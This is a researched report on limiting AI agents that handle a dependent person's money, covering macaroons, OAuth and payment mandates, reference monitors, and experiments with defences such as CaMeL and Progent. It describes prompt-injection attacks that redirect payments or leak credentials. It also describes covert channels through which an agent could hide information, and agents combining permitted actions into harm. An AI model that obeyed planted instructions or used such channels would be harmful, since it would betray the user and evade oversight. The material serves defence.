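Suppose Ana replaces her separate limits with a single grant of $400 a week for three payees. The bank issues the agent a macaroon with two caveats: c₁, "the payee is the supermarket, the pharmacy or the electricity company", and c₂, "no more than $400 a week". The agent holds c₁, c₂ and s₂. It wants a helper to do the weekly shop, so it adds c₃, "the payee is the supermarket", and c₄, "no more than $120 in total". It computes s₃ from s₂ and c₃, then s₄ from s₃ and c₄, and gives the helper the four caveats and s₄, but not s₂ or s₃. It can do this without K and without contacting the bank.

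When the helper tries to pay, the bank recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₄, and checks the payment against every caveat. A $95 payment to the supermarket goes through. A $60 payment to the pharmacy fails at c₃, although c₁ would allow it. Because a payment must satisfy all the caveats, adding one can shrink the set of permitted payments but never expand it. Under the 2006 power-of-attorney act, by contrast, the broader of two overlapping grants prevails by default.

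To remove the $120 limit, the helper would have to present the first three caveats with s₃, but it has only s₄ and can't compute s₃ from it. If it changes $120 to $220 in the text, the bank's recomputed signature won't match. López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, proved that removing or altering caveats is infeasible even for holders who pool their macaroons. The proof assumes that the keyed function is pseudorandom, meaning that no feasible test can distinguish its outputs from random ones. The result holds in the limit of long keys, and López-Alt notes that a real system needs a separate calculation for its own key length.

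The added caveats restrict the helper but not the agent, which still holds s₂. If the agent carelessly forwards its own macaroon, the helper receives the full $400 grant even though the cryptography has worked correctly.

A caveat can also require someone else's confirmation. The bank might issue the macaroon on condition that Ana approves each payment through a service on her phone. The caveat contains two encrypted copies of a new key, one readable by the approval service and the other by the bank. If Ana approves, the service uses the key to produce a second, short-lived macaroon, which the helper presents with the first. The bank can verify her approval without contacting the service. In Birgisson and colleagues' design, the helper also binds the two macaroons together before sending them, so a dishonest website that receives the approval can't reuse it elsewhere.

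The design has two weaknesses. Anyone who obtains a plain macaroon can use it, although a caveat can tie it to one device. And only the bank can check a macaroon, because checking requires K and anyone with K could issue a macaroon without limits. The supermarket therefore can't verify the helper's authority before it packs the order. A version with public-key signatures would solve this second problem, but it needs more computation. On the designers' test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and a common kind of public-key signature took 458. The difference matters to a large web service, but not to a household that makes a few payments a week. Birgisson and colleagues also suggested using macaroons as the tokens in OAuth, a standard way to give one service access to another.

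The bank can cancel the whole grant by deleting its record of K, which disables the agent's macaroon and every macaroon derived from it. To cancel only the helper's macaroon, the bank needs a list of withdrawn macaroons or a caveat with an early expiry time. Making a macaroon takes so little computation that each one can be set to expire within seconds.

### How $400 becomes $1,200

The bank can check the payee from the payment itself. To check "no more than $400 a week", it must also know about earlier payments, which the chain of signatures doesn't record. If the agent starts three helpers and gives each a $400 macaroon marked with that helper's name, the helpers can spend $1,200 a week between them if the bank keeps a separate count for each, but only $400 if it keeps one count for all three.

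| What the agent gives the three helpers | What the bank checks | Most they can spend together in a week |
|---|---|---|
| $400 each | Each payment on its own | No fixed maximum |
| $400 each | A running total for each helper | $1,200 |
| $400 each | One running total for Ana's whole grant | $400 |
| $150, $150 and $100 | A running total for each helper | $400 |

No helper breaks a rule in any of these cases. If each helper starts more helpers and each one's spending is totaled separately, the spending multiplies again.

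Dividing the money in advance avoids a shared counter, but it wastes some of the allowance. A helper with $150 can't place a $160 order even if the others have spent nothing. The agent also keeps its own $400 macaroon, so it could spend $400 on top of what the helpers spend. And the scheme relies on the agent to divide the money correctly, so it does little to protect Rosa from a faulty agent.

A counter for the whole grant protects Rosa if the bank updates it properly. The bank accepts a payment only if it would keep the week's total at or below $400, and then adds the payment to the total. Suppose Rosa's agent has spent $250 and two helpers each ask for $150 at the same instant. If the bank checks the total for both requests before updating it for either, both pass and the week's spending reaches $550. Zhou and Zhang note that Bounded Agents, a system that keeps shared budgets and a session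 history, comes with a proof that its limits combine correctly, but the proof holds only if the system admits actions one at a time. A bank can do this for one account, but it is harder if the agent can also charge a card that the supermarket has on file, because the two companies then keep separate totals. Surapani and colleagues name limits on totals as one of two principal unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

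Even a perfect counter doesn't control what the money buys. A helper that may pay only the supermarket can buy $120 of gift cards, and the recipient may be able to spend them somewhere that Ana never approved. The helper has permission only to pay the supermarket, but its authority extends to everything the supermarket sells and everything a buyer can do with it. A bank that sees only a payee and an amount can't enforce "groceries only". The supermarket could, if somebody sent it the rule and it agreed to apply it. Payment mandates that describe the purchase are one attempt to send such a rule along with the money. A ban on gift cards would still let the helper buy things the person can't use, such as cat food for a woman who has no cat.

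### Whether a right can leak

Before Ana approves a set of rules, she might want to know whether anyone could use them to gain control of Rosa's savings. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a general form of this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a system as a table with a row for each party, a column for each resource, and the party's rights over the resource in each cell. Commands can change the table when certain rights are present. The three proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a particular right can leak to somebody who should not have it.

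The proof shows how to write commands that make the table imitate any computer program, so that the right leaks if and only if the program finishes. A general test for leaks would therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general test can do that.

The result means only that some rules make a security system impossible to analyse, and designers can choose others. Miller warns that readers often take it to mean that nobody can ever analyse a security system. Harrison and colleagues themselves showed that restricted cases are decidable, including systems in which each command makes a single change. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard that case is, but the general result still stands.

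The take-grant model is the best-known decidable system. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that an algorithm can answer the question for their system in time proportional to the system's size. The model represents rights as arrows in a diagram. A party with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a party with the "grant" right can give the other any right of its own. If everyone in the diagram can act, a right over Rosa's savings can reach the helper only if a path of take and grant arrows, pointing either way, connects the helper to someone who already has that right, which a program can check by following the arrows.

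The answer assumes that everyone on the path cooperates in the leak. If Ana has a right over the savings and can grant rights to the agent, and the agent can grant rights to the helper, then the right can leak. This is correct but doesn't help Ana much, because she doesn't intend to grant the right.

Miller therefore distinguishes three sets. EA is the authority that a party will eventually have, TA is the most that the pattern of connections could allow, and BA is a bound that also uses the known behaviour of some programs. They nest as EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA. Nobody can feasibly compute EA, because it depends on everything every program will do. TA is easy to compute, but relying on it alone rules out many harmless arrangements. BA is practical, but requires at least a few programs simple enough to understand, such as a forwarder or a payment checker. The language model inside an agent is currently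 too complex to understand in this way, so a cautious analyst should assume that the agent might do anything its references allow.

### Confinement and people who act for others

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, how to let an untrusted program work on private data without letting it pass the data on. Miller and Shapiro compare a solution to buying a pocket calculator. The buyer may not trust the manufacturer, but she can see that no wires come out of the box. In software, the vendor supplies only code, and the customer starts the program and chooses every reference it begins with.

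Ana could use this arrangement for a tool that reads Rosa's bank statements and works out whether Rosa qualifies for a heating subsidy. If the tool starts with access only to the statements and a place to write its answer, it has no connection through which to report to its maker. But if it runs on the maker's website, Ana can't inspect its other connections and the guarantee doesn't apply. The same is true of any AI agent whose model runs on its provider's servers, however tightly the provider limits the agent's tools.

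The proofs cover only communication through the system's official channels. Lampson had already pointed out that a program could hide information in the bill for its services or in how heavily it uses the machine. An agent that cannot send messages but can order groceries might hide information in its choice of items. Miller and Shapiro explicitly exclude these covert channels because they analyse models rather than working machines.

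Confinement also requires the system to distinguish sending a capability from sending ordinary data. A macaroon is a string of characters, so any program that can send text can send a macaroon. If the string is in the model's working text, the agent might follow an injected instruction to email it to a stranger. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey keep credentials in a separate program. The model can request actions from that program but cannot read the credentials.

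Even if nobody can copy a credential, its holder can still act as a proxy by using her own permission on another person's behalf. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to a file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever he asks, so Bob has authority over the file. Suppose Ana refuses to let her brother use their mother Rosa's money. He can ask Rosa to have the agent order his groceries along with hers, then collect them from her kitchen. Every payment would satisfy Ana's rules, and software can't reliably tell this from a mother buying food for her son, which Rosa may be happy to do. Ana can only limit how much the arrangement costs, because proxies can't lend more authority than they have.

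### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor is a program that watches another program's actions and can intervene. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that if a monitor can only stop the program, every rule it can enforce is a safety property. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point, after finitely many steps, from which every possible continuation also breaks it.

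"Never pay anyone outside the list" and "never spend more than $400 in a week" are safety properties, because once the agent breaks either rule, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The electricity bill eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because the agent could still pay it at any later time. A monitor that must allow every good run can therefore never stop the agent for not having paid. Adding a deadline, such as the 30th, makes the rule a safety property, because the agent can't undo a missed deadline. But the monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the agent on the 30th doesn't pay the bill. Schneider's condition, that an enforceable rule must be a safety property, is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

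Privacy rules can fall outside the class as well. Suppose Ana wants the helper's messages to reveal nothing about her mother's health. Testing this would require comparing the messages with those the helper would have sent if Rosa's health had been different, but a monitor observes only what actually happened. It can block the helper from reading the medical file at all, but that is stricter than what Ana asked for.

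A monitor is even less able to enforce "act in Rosa's interest". Whether a $300 gift to her niece serves Rosa depends on what she wants, what else she needs the money for and perhaps what happens next year, and the sequence of payments contains none of this information. An agent that did nothing would satisfy every rule that only forbids actions, but Rosa would lose her electricity because the bill wasn't paid. Ana can replace the duty with rules that a monitor can check, such as "no gift above $100 without approval", but such a rule will block some gifts that Rosa should make and allow some that she shouldn't.

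In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors, called edit automata, that can halt a program, suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. Suppose Ana allows a transfer out of savings only if a payment to the care home follows it. A monitor that can only halt the agent must allow or block the transfer before the agent submits the payment. An edit automaton can hold the transfer back until the agent submits the payment, then release both. If the payment never comes, the money stays in savings. This technique lets monitors enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

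However, the agent must be able to continue while the transfer is pending. If it won't submit the payment until the money arrives, the agent and the monitor will wait for each other forever. A monitor that can insert actions could even pay an overdue bill itself, but then somebody has to specify when it should do so and check the monitor as carefully as the agent. An edit automaton also still needs a rule about sequences of actions, so the extra power doesn't help enforce "in Rosa's interest" until someone has translated the phrase into such a rule.

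### Permitted actions that add up to harm

If a fraudster persuades Rosa to add $100 of gift cards to every weekly shop, the payments can all go to approved payees and stay within the weekly limit. After a year she has lost $5,200. In principle, a monitor can prevent this if someone has thought of the right rule beforehand. For example, "No more than $100 of gift cards in any month" is a safety property, and a monitor with access to the items in each order and a record of earlier orders can enforce it.

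Harm may also come from agents sharing information. An article published by O'Reilly describes an agent with permission to read a company's quarterly revenue. The agent asks a charting agent for a graph, and the charting agent sends the figures to a drawing service outside the company. Each agent stays within its scope as it understands it, but no person would have approved the result. The example is hypothetical, and its author has a reason to stress the problem because he is developing a protocol to solve it, but the mechanism is plausible. Something similar could happen to Rosa if one delivery firm received her grocery orders, her prescriptions and the times of her clinic appointments. The firm could infer that she is ill, that she lives alone and when her house is empty.

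Zhou and Zhang describe several monitors that check combinations of actions, for example by recording events in a graph and searching it for forbidden patterns. A monitor can check only the events it observes, so if Rosa uses agents from two companies, each company's monitor may see only part of the pattern. The number of combinations is also a problem. An agent with 30 tools has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 sets of three, before considering amounts or recipients. Ana won't write rules for those, and a provider could cover only the combinations it expects. Limits on totals, short expiry times and a small set of tools are cruder, but they restrict even combinations that nobody foresaw.

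### What the proofs assume about people

All these guarantees assume that the action passes through the check, so a macaroon's caveats have no effect on payments that Rosa makes herself.

The theorems also treat the rules as correct. The bank will find the signature valid whether Ana's caveats are honest, mistaken or selfish.

But the construction can limit a guardian if somebody adds the limit before she receives her credential. While Rosa still has capacity, she could ask the bank to give Ana a macaroon with a caveat that Rosa's son must confirm any payment to Ana. Ana could add further limits for the agent, but she could not remove that one. The bank, which holds K, could still issue her a new macaroon without the caveat, so Rosa would also need the bank to agree not to do so at Ana's request alone.

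## Protocol designs: credentials that carry a guardian's limits

A macaroon can carry limits that its holder cannot remove, but Ana's limits will reach the bank only if the bank, the agent's provider and the shops agree on a format. Protocol specifications define such formats. They are good evidence of what a limit can express and which company should check it, but they are not evidence that any company has built the check. For example, Ana might want the agent to order $90 of prescription medicine for Rosa and be able to do little else with Rosa's money.

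### An OAuth grant, step by step

With OAuth, a user gives an app an access token, a string that stands for limited access, instead of her password. According to *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), an app that has her password gets much more access than it needs, and she can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other app too.

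If Rosa's bank supports OAuth, a grant to her agent has seven steps:

1. The agent asks the bank's authorisation server for access to Rosa's account.
2. Rosa signs in at the bank and approves the request. The agent never receives her password.
3. The bank sends the agent a grant, a temporary proof of her approval.
4. The agent identifies itself to the authorisation server and presents the grant.
5. The server checks both and issues an access token.
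6. The agent sends the token to the bank's payment service along with a payment request.
7. The payment service checks the token and, if it is valid, makes the payment.

Each service defines the scopes that an OAuth token can have. A bank might offer two, "read transactions" and "make payments". The pharmacy order needs the second, which would also let the agent send $900 to a stranger because neither scope limits the recipient, amount or purpose. The bank could define a separate scope for every payee and amount, but the list would soon become unmanageable.

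Cancelling a grant can also take time, because the bank applies its policies when it issues a token, and the payment service may then check only the token itself. A token the bank has already issued may work until it expires, unless the payment service checks it with the authorisation server each time. Hardt and colleagues therefore make access tokens short-lived. The agent gets new ones by presenting a longer-lived refresh token, which the bank can refuse once the user has revoked the agent's access.

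### Adding the amount and the recipient

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines a structured field that can replace a simple scope. Its main example is a request to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a stated account number. Rosa's agent could use the same format to request a $90 payment to her pharmacy. The bank would show those details on the approval screen, and its servers would enforce them. A bank must reject any request with a field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of being ignored.

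People reviewing a request can misread this format. If one entry lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", the app is requesting all four combinations. An app that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries. Someone in Ana's position could read all four words and still miss that she was approving changes to the contact list.

These requests are also hard for software to process. Adding a caveat to a macaroon can only narrow it, but Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to tell whether one detailed request is narrower than another, because each service defines the fields in its own way. Apps also have to learn those fields through private agreements with each service. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes that services publish descriptions that apps can read automatically,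 though the bank still couldn't check what was in the parcel, however good the descriptions were.

### Passing a token to a helper

If the agent gives the pharmacy order to a helper, the helper needs a token too. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade one token for another, which may have a narrower scope. In what they call impersonation, the helper's token identifies only Rosa, so the bank can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the token names Rosa as the person represented and the helper as the actor, and it can also list earlier actors in the chain. Delegation would give Ana a much more useful record if something went wrong.

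The exchange weakens revocation, however. Jones and colleagues treat the exchange as a one-time event that does not closely tie the new token to the old one. A service may cancel both together, but the protocol doesn't require it to. If Ana revokes the agent's token, the helper may still be able to pay, much as Social Security kept paying payees it had terminated.

A standard called DPoP protects against theft by tying a token to a secret key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, points out that the proof of this key covers the web address and type of a request but not its contents, so it would not reveal that somebody had changed $90 to $900. Silverlock wants the software around the agent to finalize the whole request, check it, and then send exactly what it checked. He would also remove some of the agent's abilities once it reads protected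 data. After reading Rosa's prescription, for example, the agent might still be able to order from the pharmacy but not email anybody until a new task begins.

### A delegation credential for agents

South and colleagues extend OAuth with a credential designed for AI agents. It combines three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and known limitations.
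- The delegation token authorises that agent to act for that person. It refers to the other two tokens, states any limits on scope, and should include an expiry time or an address for checking revocation.

The person who delegates signs the third token. A pharmacy that trusts the identity provider can then check who the agent represents and what the agent may do, which the pharmacy cannot learn from a prompt.

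South and colleagues also distinguish task scoping ("reorder Rosa's blood pressure tablets") from resource scoping ("this pharmacy's ordering service and this card"). People find tasks easier to state, but a conventional program can enforce resource limits more reliably because the resources can be listed. South and colleagues therefore recommend structured resource limits as the foundation, with plain-language task limits as added guidance. A language model could translate Ana's instructions into structured rules for her to review. They concede that reviewers may miss translation errors, especially in long policies.

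### Requiring both Rosa and Ana to agree

A token's contents stay fixed after a service issues it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, instead keep delegations in a graph of relationships, which a service consults whenever an agent tries to do something. If somebody removes a delegation, the next check takes the change into account. They define six types of delegation, four of which go beyond handing over all or part of one's authority:

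| Type | What it adds | How Ana might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The delegation holds only in stated circumstances | Orders only for delivery to Rosa's address |
| Temporal | The condition is a period of time | Authority that expires after an hour |
| Depth-bounded | Authority can pass through at most K further agents | K = 0 forbids helpers; K = 1 lets the agent appoint a helper that cannot appoint another |
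| Group | Several people must authorise the delegation | Rosa and Ana must both approve a large payment |

Ibrahim and Li proved that, under their rules, an agent can have access only if some human has that access, a valid chain of delegations connects that human to the agent, and the agent is working in a suitable scope. One such human is enough, so if Rosa and Ana can both pay from an account, either can authorise the agent alone. If both do and Ana later withdraws her delegation, the agent keeps its access as long as Rosa's stands.

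Group delegation changes this. Suppose payments above $500 need two approvals and the agent wants to pay a roofer $3,000. It requests a delegation that covers that payee and amount, lasts an hour and has a depth of zero. The service asks Rosa and Ana to approve it. A trusted program adds the delegation to the graph only if both agree, so the agent can't pay if either refuses or doesn't answer. The $90 pharmacy order, which is below the threshold, needs only an ordinary delegation. Six payments of $500 to the roofer would also need only ordinary delegations, so Ana needs a limit on the total as well.

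Ibrahim and Li only sketch group approval. The check happens before a delegation enters the graph, and their rule language has no general way to count approvals later. If Ana changes her mind during the hour, somebody has to delete the delegation. But the language has an "and" operator, so a bank could record one delegation from Rosa and another from Ana, and require both at every payment. Either woman could then stop the agent by withdrawing hers. This is practical for two named people but clumsy for "any two of five siblings", because the rule would have to list ten pairs.

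Ibrahim and Li tested the speed of their design on synthetic data. With about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than seven milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, though the tests did not include people deciding whether to approve anything.

### A $90 order with payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It authorises purchases through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. A checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers the items, while a payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. Either kind can be open, setting conditions in advance, or closed, covering one final order.

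AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. Every check must run in conventional code, even at a company that uses a language model for other parts of the sale. The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.

Suppose the limits for Rosa's medicine are one named pharmacy, at most $100 an order and at most $150 in total before the end of the month. An order then goes as follows:

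1. The agent drafts open mandates with these limits. The trusted screen displays them and the user signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The agent puts together the order, and the pharmacy signs it at $90.
3. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key. They contain a fingerprint of the pharmacy's signed order.
4. The credential provider, the company that supplies the card details, checks the signatures, payee, amount and running total. If everything passes, it releases a payment credential.
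5. The pharmacy checks that the fingerprint matches its order and that the items meet any conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.
6. The card issuer approves the payment, declines it or asks the user for further confirmation. If it approves, the pharmacy sends the medicine.

Small changes to the order can lead to a refusal at different points:

| Change | Result |
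|---|---|
| The order comes to $105 | The credential provider refuses because the limit is $100 |
| The agent has already spent $70 | The credential provider refuses because $70 + $90 exceeds $150 |
| The agent uses another pharmacy | The credential provider refuses because the payee is not on the list |
| Somebody alters the order after the agent signs | The pharmacy refuses because the fingerprint no longer matches |
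| The agent orders $90 of cosmetics | The payment checks pass, and the pharmacy refuses only if the checkout mandate restricts the items |

The cosmetics case shows the advantage of having two mandates, because the shop can enforce a limit on items that the bank cannot see.

Some simple household rules are awkward to write as mandates. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a budget covers all the payments under one mandate and doesn't reset each week. Ana could set a weekly recurrence and a $120 maximum per payment, but a $60 order on Monday would then block a $20 order on Thursday. To allow several orders within $120 a week, somebody would have to sign a new mandate every week. The documentation also requires the maximum payment to be a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 in an example, which one company could read as about $100 and another as about $1.

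### Single-use payment cards

A single-use card is a card number that works for one purchase, usually up to a set amount. Meta's Muse agent uses such cards. For Rosa's medicine, the issuer could create a number good for one charge of up to $100. A $105 charge would fail, and so would any second charge, including one by a thief who copied the number after the purchase. The pharmacy needs no new software because it handles the payment like any other card payment.

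The card doesn't restrict what the agent buys, and it may not restrict where the agent buys it unless the issuer adds that control. It also does little to limit total spending if the agent can request unlimited new cards, so a cap on the total has to apply to the account that issues them.

Card networks are developing related methods. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Agent Pay uses network tokens in place of the real card number and records what the agent did.

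### Proving that someone is a guardian

Before a bank can accept Ana's limits, it has to know that she is entitled to set them. One way to prove this would be a digital guardianship credential built on the W3C's Verifiable Credentials standard, which defines signed statements that an issuer makes about a subject. The standard already allows someone other than the subject to hold a credential, as when a parent holds a child's. A court could issue a conservator a credential showing that she may approve Rosa's payments above $500 until a certain date. She could prove her power over payments without disclosing Rosa's diagnosis, because verifiable credentials can support selective disclosure.

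Ana's case is harder because her authority comes from a private document. A notary could confirm that Rosa signed it, but not that she still had capacity last week or hasn't since revoked it, so somebody would have to keep the credential's status up to date. South and colleagues note that revocation works well in existing OAuth-based systems but takes extra work with verifiable credentials.

User-Managed Access (UMA), another extension of OAuth, lets a person manage access to resources on many services through one authorisation server. South and colleagues suggest it for a user with several AI agents, who could set one policy for all of them. Ana could set the rules in one place if the server let her manage Rosa's policy, but their proposal gives control to the user, who here would be Rosa.

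### Limits on someone else's consent

A guardian needs to be able to approve requests and withdraw her approval. She also needs the service to refuse any request that only the dependent user has approved.

| Design | Is there a place for a person who limits someone else's consent? | Can that person revoke the agent's access? |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth, with simple or detailed scopes | No, but a bank could add one | Only if the bank lets her manage the account |
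| Token exchange | No, only for the person represented and those acting for her | Yes, if the service lets her, but exchanged tokens may survive |
| Delegation token | No, because the user signs it | Only if the revocation service accepts her request |
| Group delegation | Yes, as a required approver | Yes, if the service lets her remove the delegation and no other one covers the payment |
| AP2 mandate | No, because the user signs it | The payment specification provides for expiry but has no separate revocation step |
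| Single-use card | Only if she controls the card account | Yes, by cancelling unused cards and refusing new ones |
| User-Managed Access | Only if she controls the owner's policy | Yes, from one place |
| Guardianship credential | Yes | Only at services that recognise it |

OAuth comes close to having such a place because it lets each bank decide how account owners sign in. A bank with Ana's power of attorney on file could show her the approval screen. But unless the bank also changed its own rules, Rosa could approve a second token with much wider permissions the next day. The delegation token has a different problem. If Ana signs it with her own identity, the pharmacy will see an agent acting for Ana rather than for Rosa.

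The role is missing from AP2 partly on principle. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says "the user must always be the ultimate authority". That protects Rosa from an agent, and perhaps from a controlling daughter, but it provides no rule for the days when Rosa has agreed to give Ana a veto. These designs suit an employer much better, because the company itself can approve the agent's access.

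Giving Ana a role also exposes her mother's purchases, including medicine. Silverlock describes the same problem with workplace agents that serve people with different permissions, and writes that he is "not comfortable" saying anyone can build access control for this end to end today. He suggests separating the work for each person or limiting a shared agent to information everyone may see. With the second option, the agent could tell Ana only that the $90 payment was within the limits.

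### From specification to use

OAuth is widely used, although version 2.1 was still a draft in October 2026. AP2 is much less established. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, reports that Google has donated the protocol to it and that version 0.2 adds support for purchases made while the user is absent. On its page *AP2*, Lumar, a company that scans websites for compatibility with agents, described adoption in July 2026 as "early pilots" and said the named adopters were still running trials or keeping the feature switched off for most users. FARIGATE has documented a checker for AP2 mandates but does not claim that the checker is certified.

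A shop also has to opt in. In the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, *AP2 Mandates* makes mandates active only if both the shop and the agent's platform declare support. If Rosa's pharmacy doesn't declare support, the mandates in the example have no effect. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that today's payment infrastructure has limited support for delegating authority to software.

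Readers cannot learn from a specification how often companies skip a check or how many people understand the screen they sign. Surapani and colleagues looked for systems in which every important action could be traced to a person, stayed within what that person had delegated, and could be challenged afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably met all three conditions from start to finish.

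AP2's signed records should help with the third condition if the agent buys the wrong thing. But they could hurt Rosa if a caller talks her into approving a purchase on the trusted screen. Her valid signature would give the shop strong evidence that she authorised the order, but it wouldn't show whether she understood it.

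## Experiments on AI agents working under enforced permissions

Researchers have built several programs that check an agent's actions against a set of rules, and have tested them on agents working in simulated accounts. The results give some idea of how often these programs stop an unauthorised action and how often they stop the agent from doing its job. In nearly all of the tests, the attacker is an outsider and the user is the person to protect, so the results are weaker evidence for a household like Rosa's.

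### How the tests work

Many of the tests use AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated accounts for banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. Researchers plant prompt injections in material the agent has to read. They then measure utility, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, and the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which it carries out the planted instructions.

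*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task in which a user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The rent is going up, so the agent should change a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice can also contain planted instructions to redirect a different standing order to a stranger's account. Both changes use the same tool with different details, so a check based only on the tool's name has to allow both or block both.

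The attack success rate depends on the model as well as the checker, because an attack fails if the model ignores the planted text, even when the checker would have allowed the attack. Sharma and colleagues found that one of AgentDojo's main attacks no longer worked on their agent even without a checker, so they could not use it to compare checkers. A low attack success rate with a recent model is therefore poor evidence that a checker works.

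### CaMeL: keeping the plan away from untrusted data

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, explains its parts. Suppose Rosa asks for the electricity bill in her inbox to be paid:

1. A planning model reads Rosa's request, but not the email, and writes a short program to find the bill, extract the amount and pay the company.
2. A conventional interpreter runs the program and makes every tool call.
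3. A second model reads the email and extracts the amount. It can't send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores the amount with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the payment, a policy examines the tool, the details of the call and their tags, and allows or denies it.

CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, although they label data and do not grant access as a macaroon does.

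An instruction in the email to pay a stranger can't change the plan, because the planning model never receives it. The email can still give a false amount. A policy could refuse any amount that comes only from an email, but it would also refuse genuine bills that arrive that way. On the landlord task, CaMeL refused the correct new rent, probably because the figure came from a document that an outsider could have written.

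Sharma and colleagues ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo with no attacks. An agent using Anthropic's Sonnet 5 completed 86.6% of the tasks without CaMeL and 64.9% with it. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, the agent completed 77.3% without CaMeL and 73.2% with it. They also tested whether CaMeL would permit the calls that AgentDojo's attacks rely on. It permitted them for 16 of 609 attacks, the fewest of the five systems they tested in standard form.

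CaMeL's plans are also hard to analyse before they run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this to the planning model writing them in a restricted version of the Python programming language.

### Progent: rules on each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule might be "allow a payment if the payee is the water company and the amount is at most $200". Rules that forbid take precedence, and the checker blocks any call that matches no rule. It sends the agent the reason for a block, so the agent can try something else.

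In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A change is a narrowing if the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks this condition. Progent applies narrowings automatically and treats any other change as an expansion, which needs approval.

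Suppose Rosa asks the agent to deal with a to-do list that Ana has emailed her. At first the agent may only open that email. The list mentions a pharmacy order, so the model proposes an expansion of the policy to allow one. When the agent learns which pharmacy Rosa uses, the model limits orders to that pharmacy, and this narrowing needs no approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

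Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer. On Agent Security Bench, a second test set with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

In these runs, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the model wrote sensible rules, but the runs didn't test whether the solver could stop bad ones. The first policy, without updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%, but the experiment assumed that the reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients.

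### MiniScope: the smallest permissions that fit a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, studied which permissions an agent should ask for in the first place. Services such as Gmail already group their operations into OAuth scopes, and one operation often belongs to several scopes. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope uses each service's documentation to work out which scopes contain others. It then takes the agent's plan and solves this problem:

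minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

Here xᵥ is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the selected scopes must together cover every operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Suppose a plan has two operations. Scope X allows three operations, including the first in the plan, and scope Y allows five, including both. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation would select X and Y, at a total cost of 8, but Y alone covers both operations at a cost of 5.

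MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials, gives the agent only a session token, and checks each call before passing it on. The user can approve a new permission once, for the session, or permanently.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, using requests written by a language model. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Tasks that involved several services took 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 without any checks. When a language model chose the permissions instead, the same tasks took 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more each. Language models also made worse choices. Three commercial models, including GPT-5, found the smallest set of permissions in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%.

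They then examined the official connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only features for reading email, but it requested a permission that covered 50 operations, including changing and deleting email. A permission that covered 32 would have been enough.

The number of operations is a crude measure of risk, because one operation that sends money matters more to Ana than a dozen that read a calendar. Designers can substitute another measure. There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss this possibility. If the agent can find the date of Rosa's appointment in either her email or her calendar, neither permission contains the other, and somebody has to decide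 which intrusion is worse.

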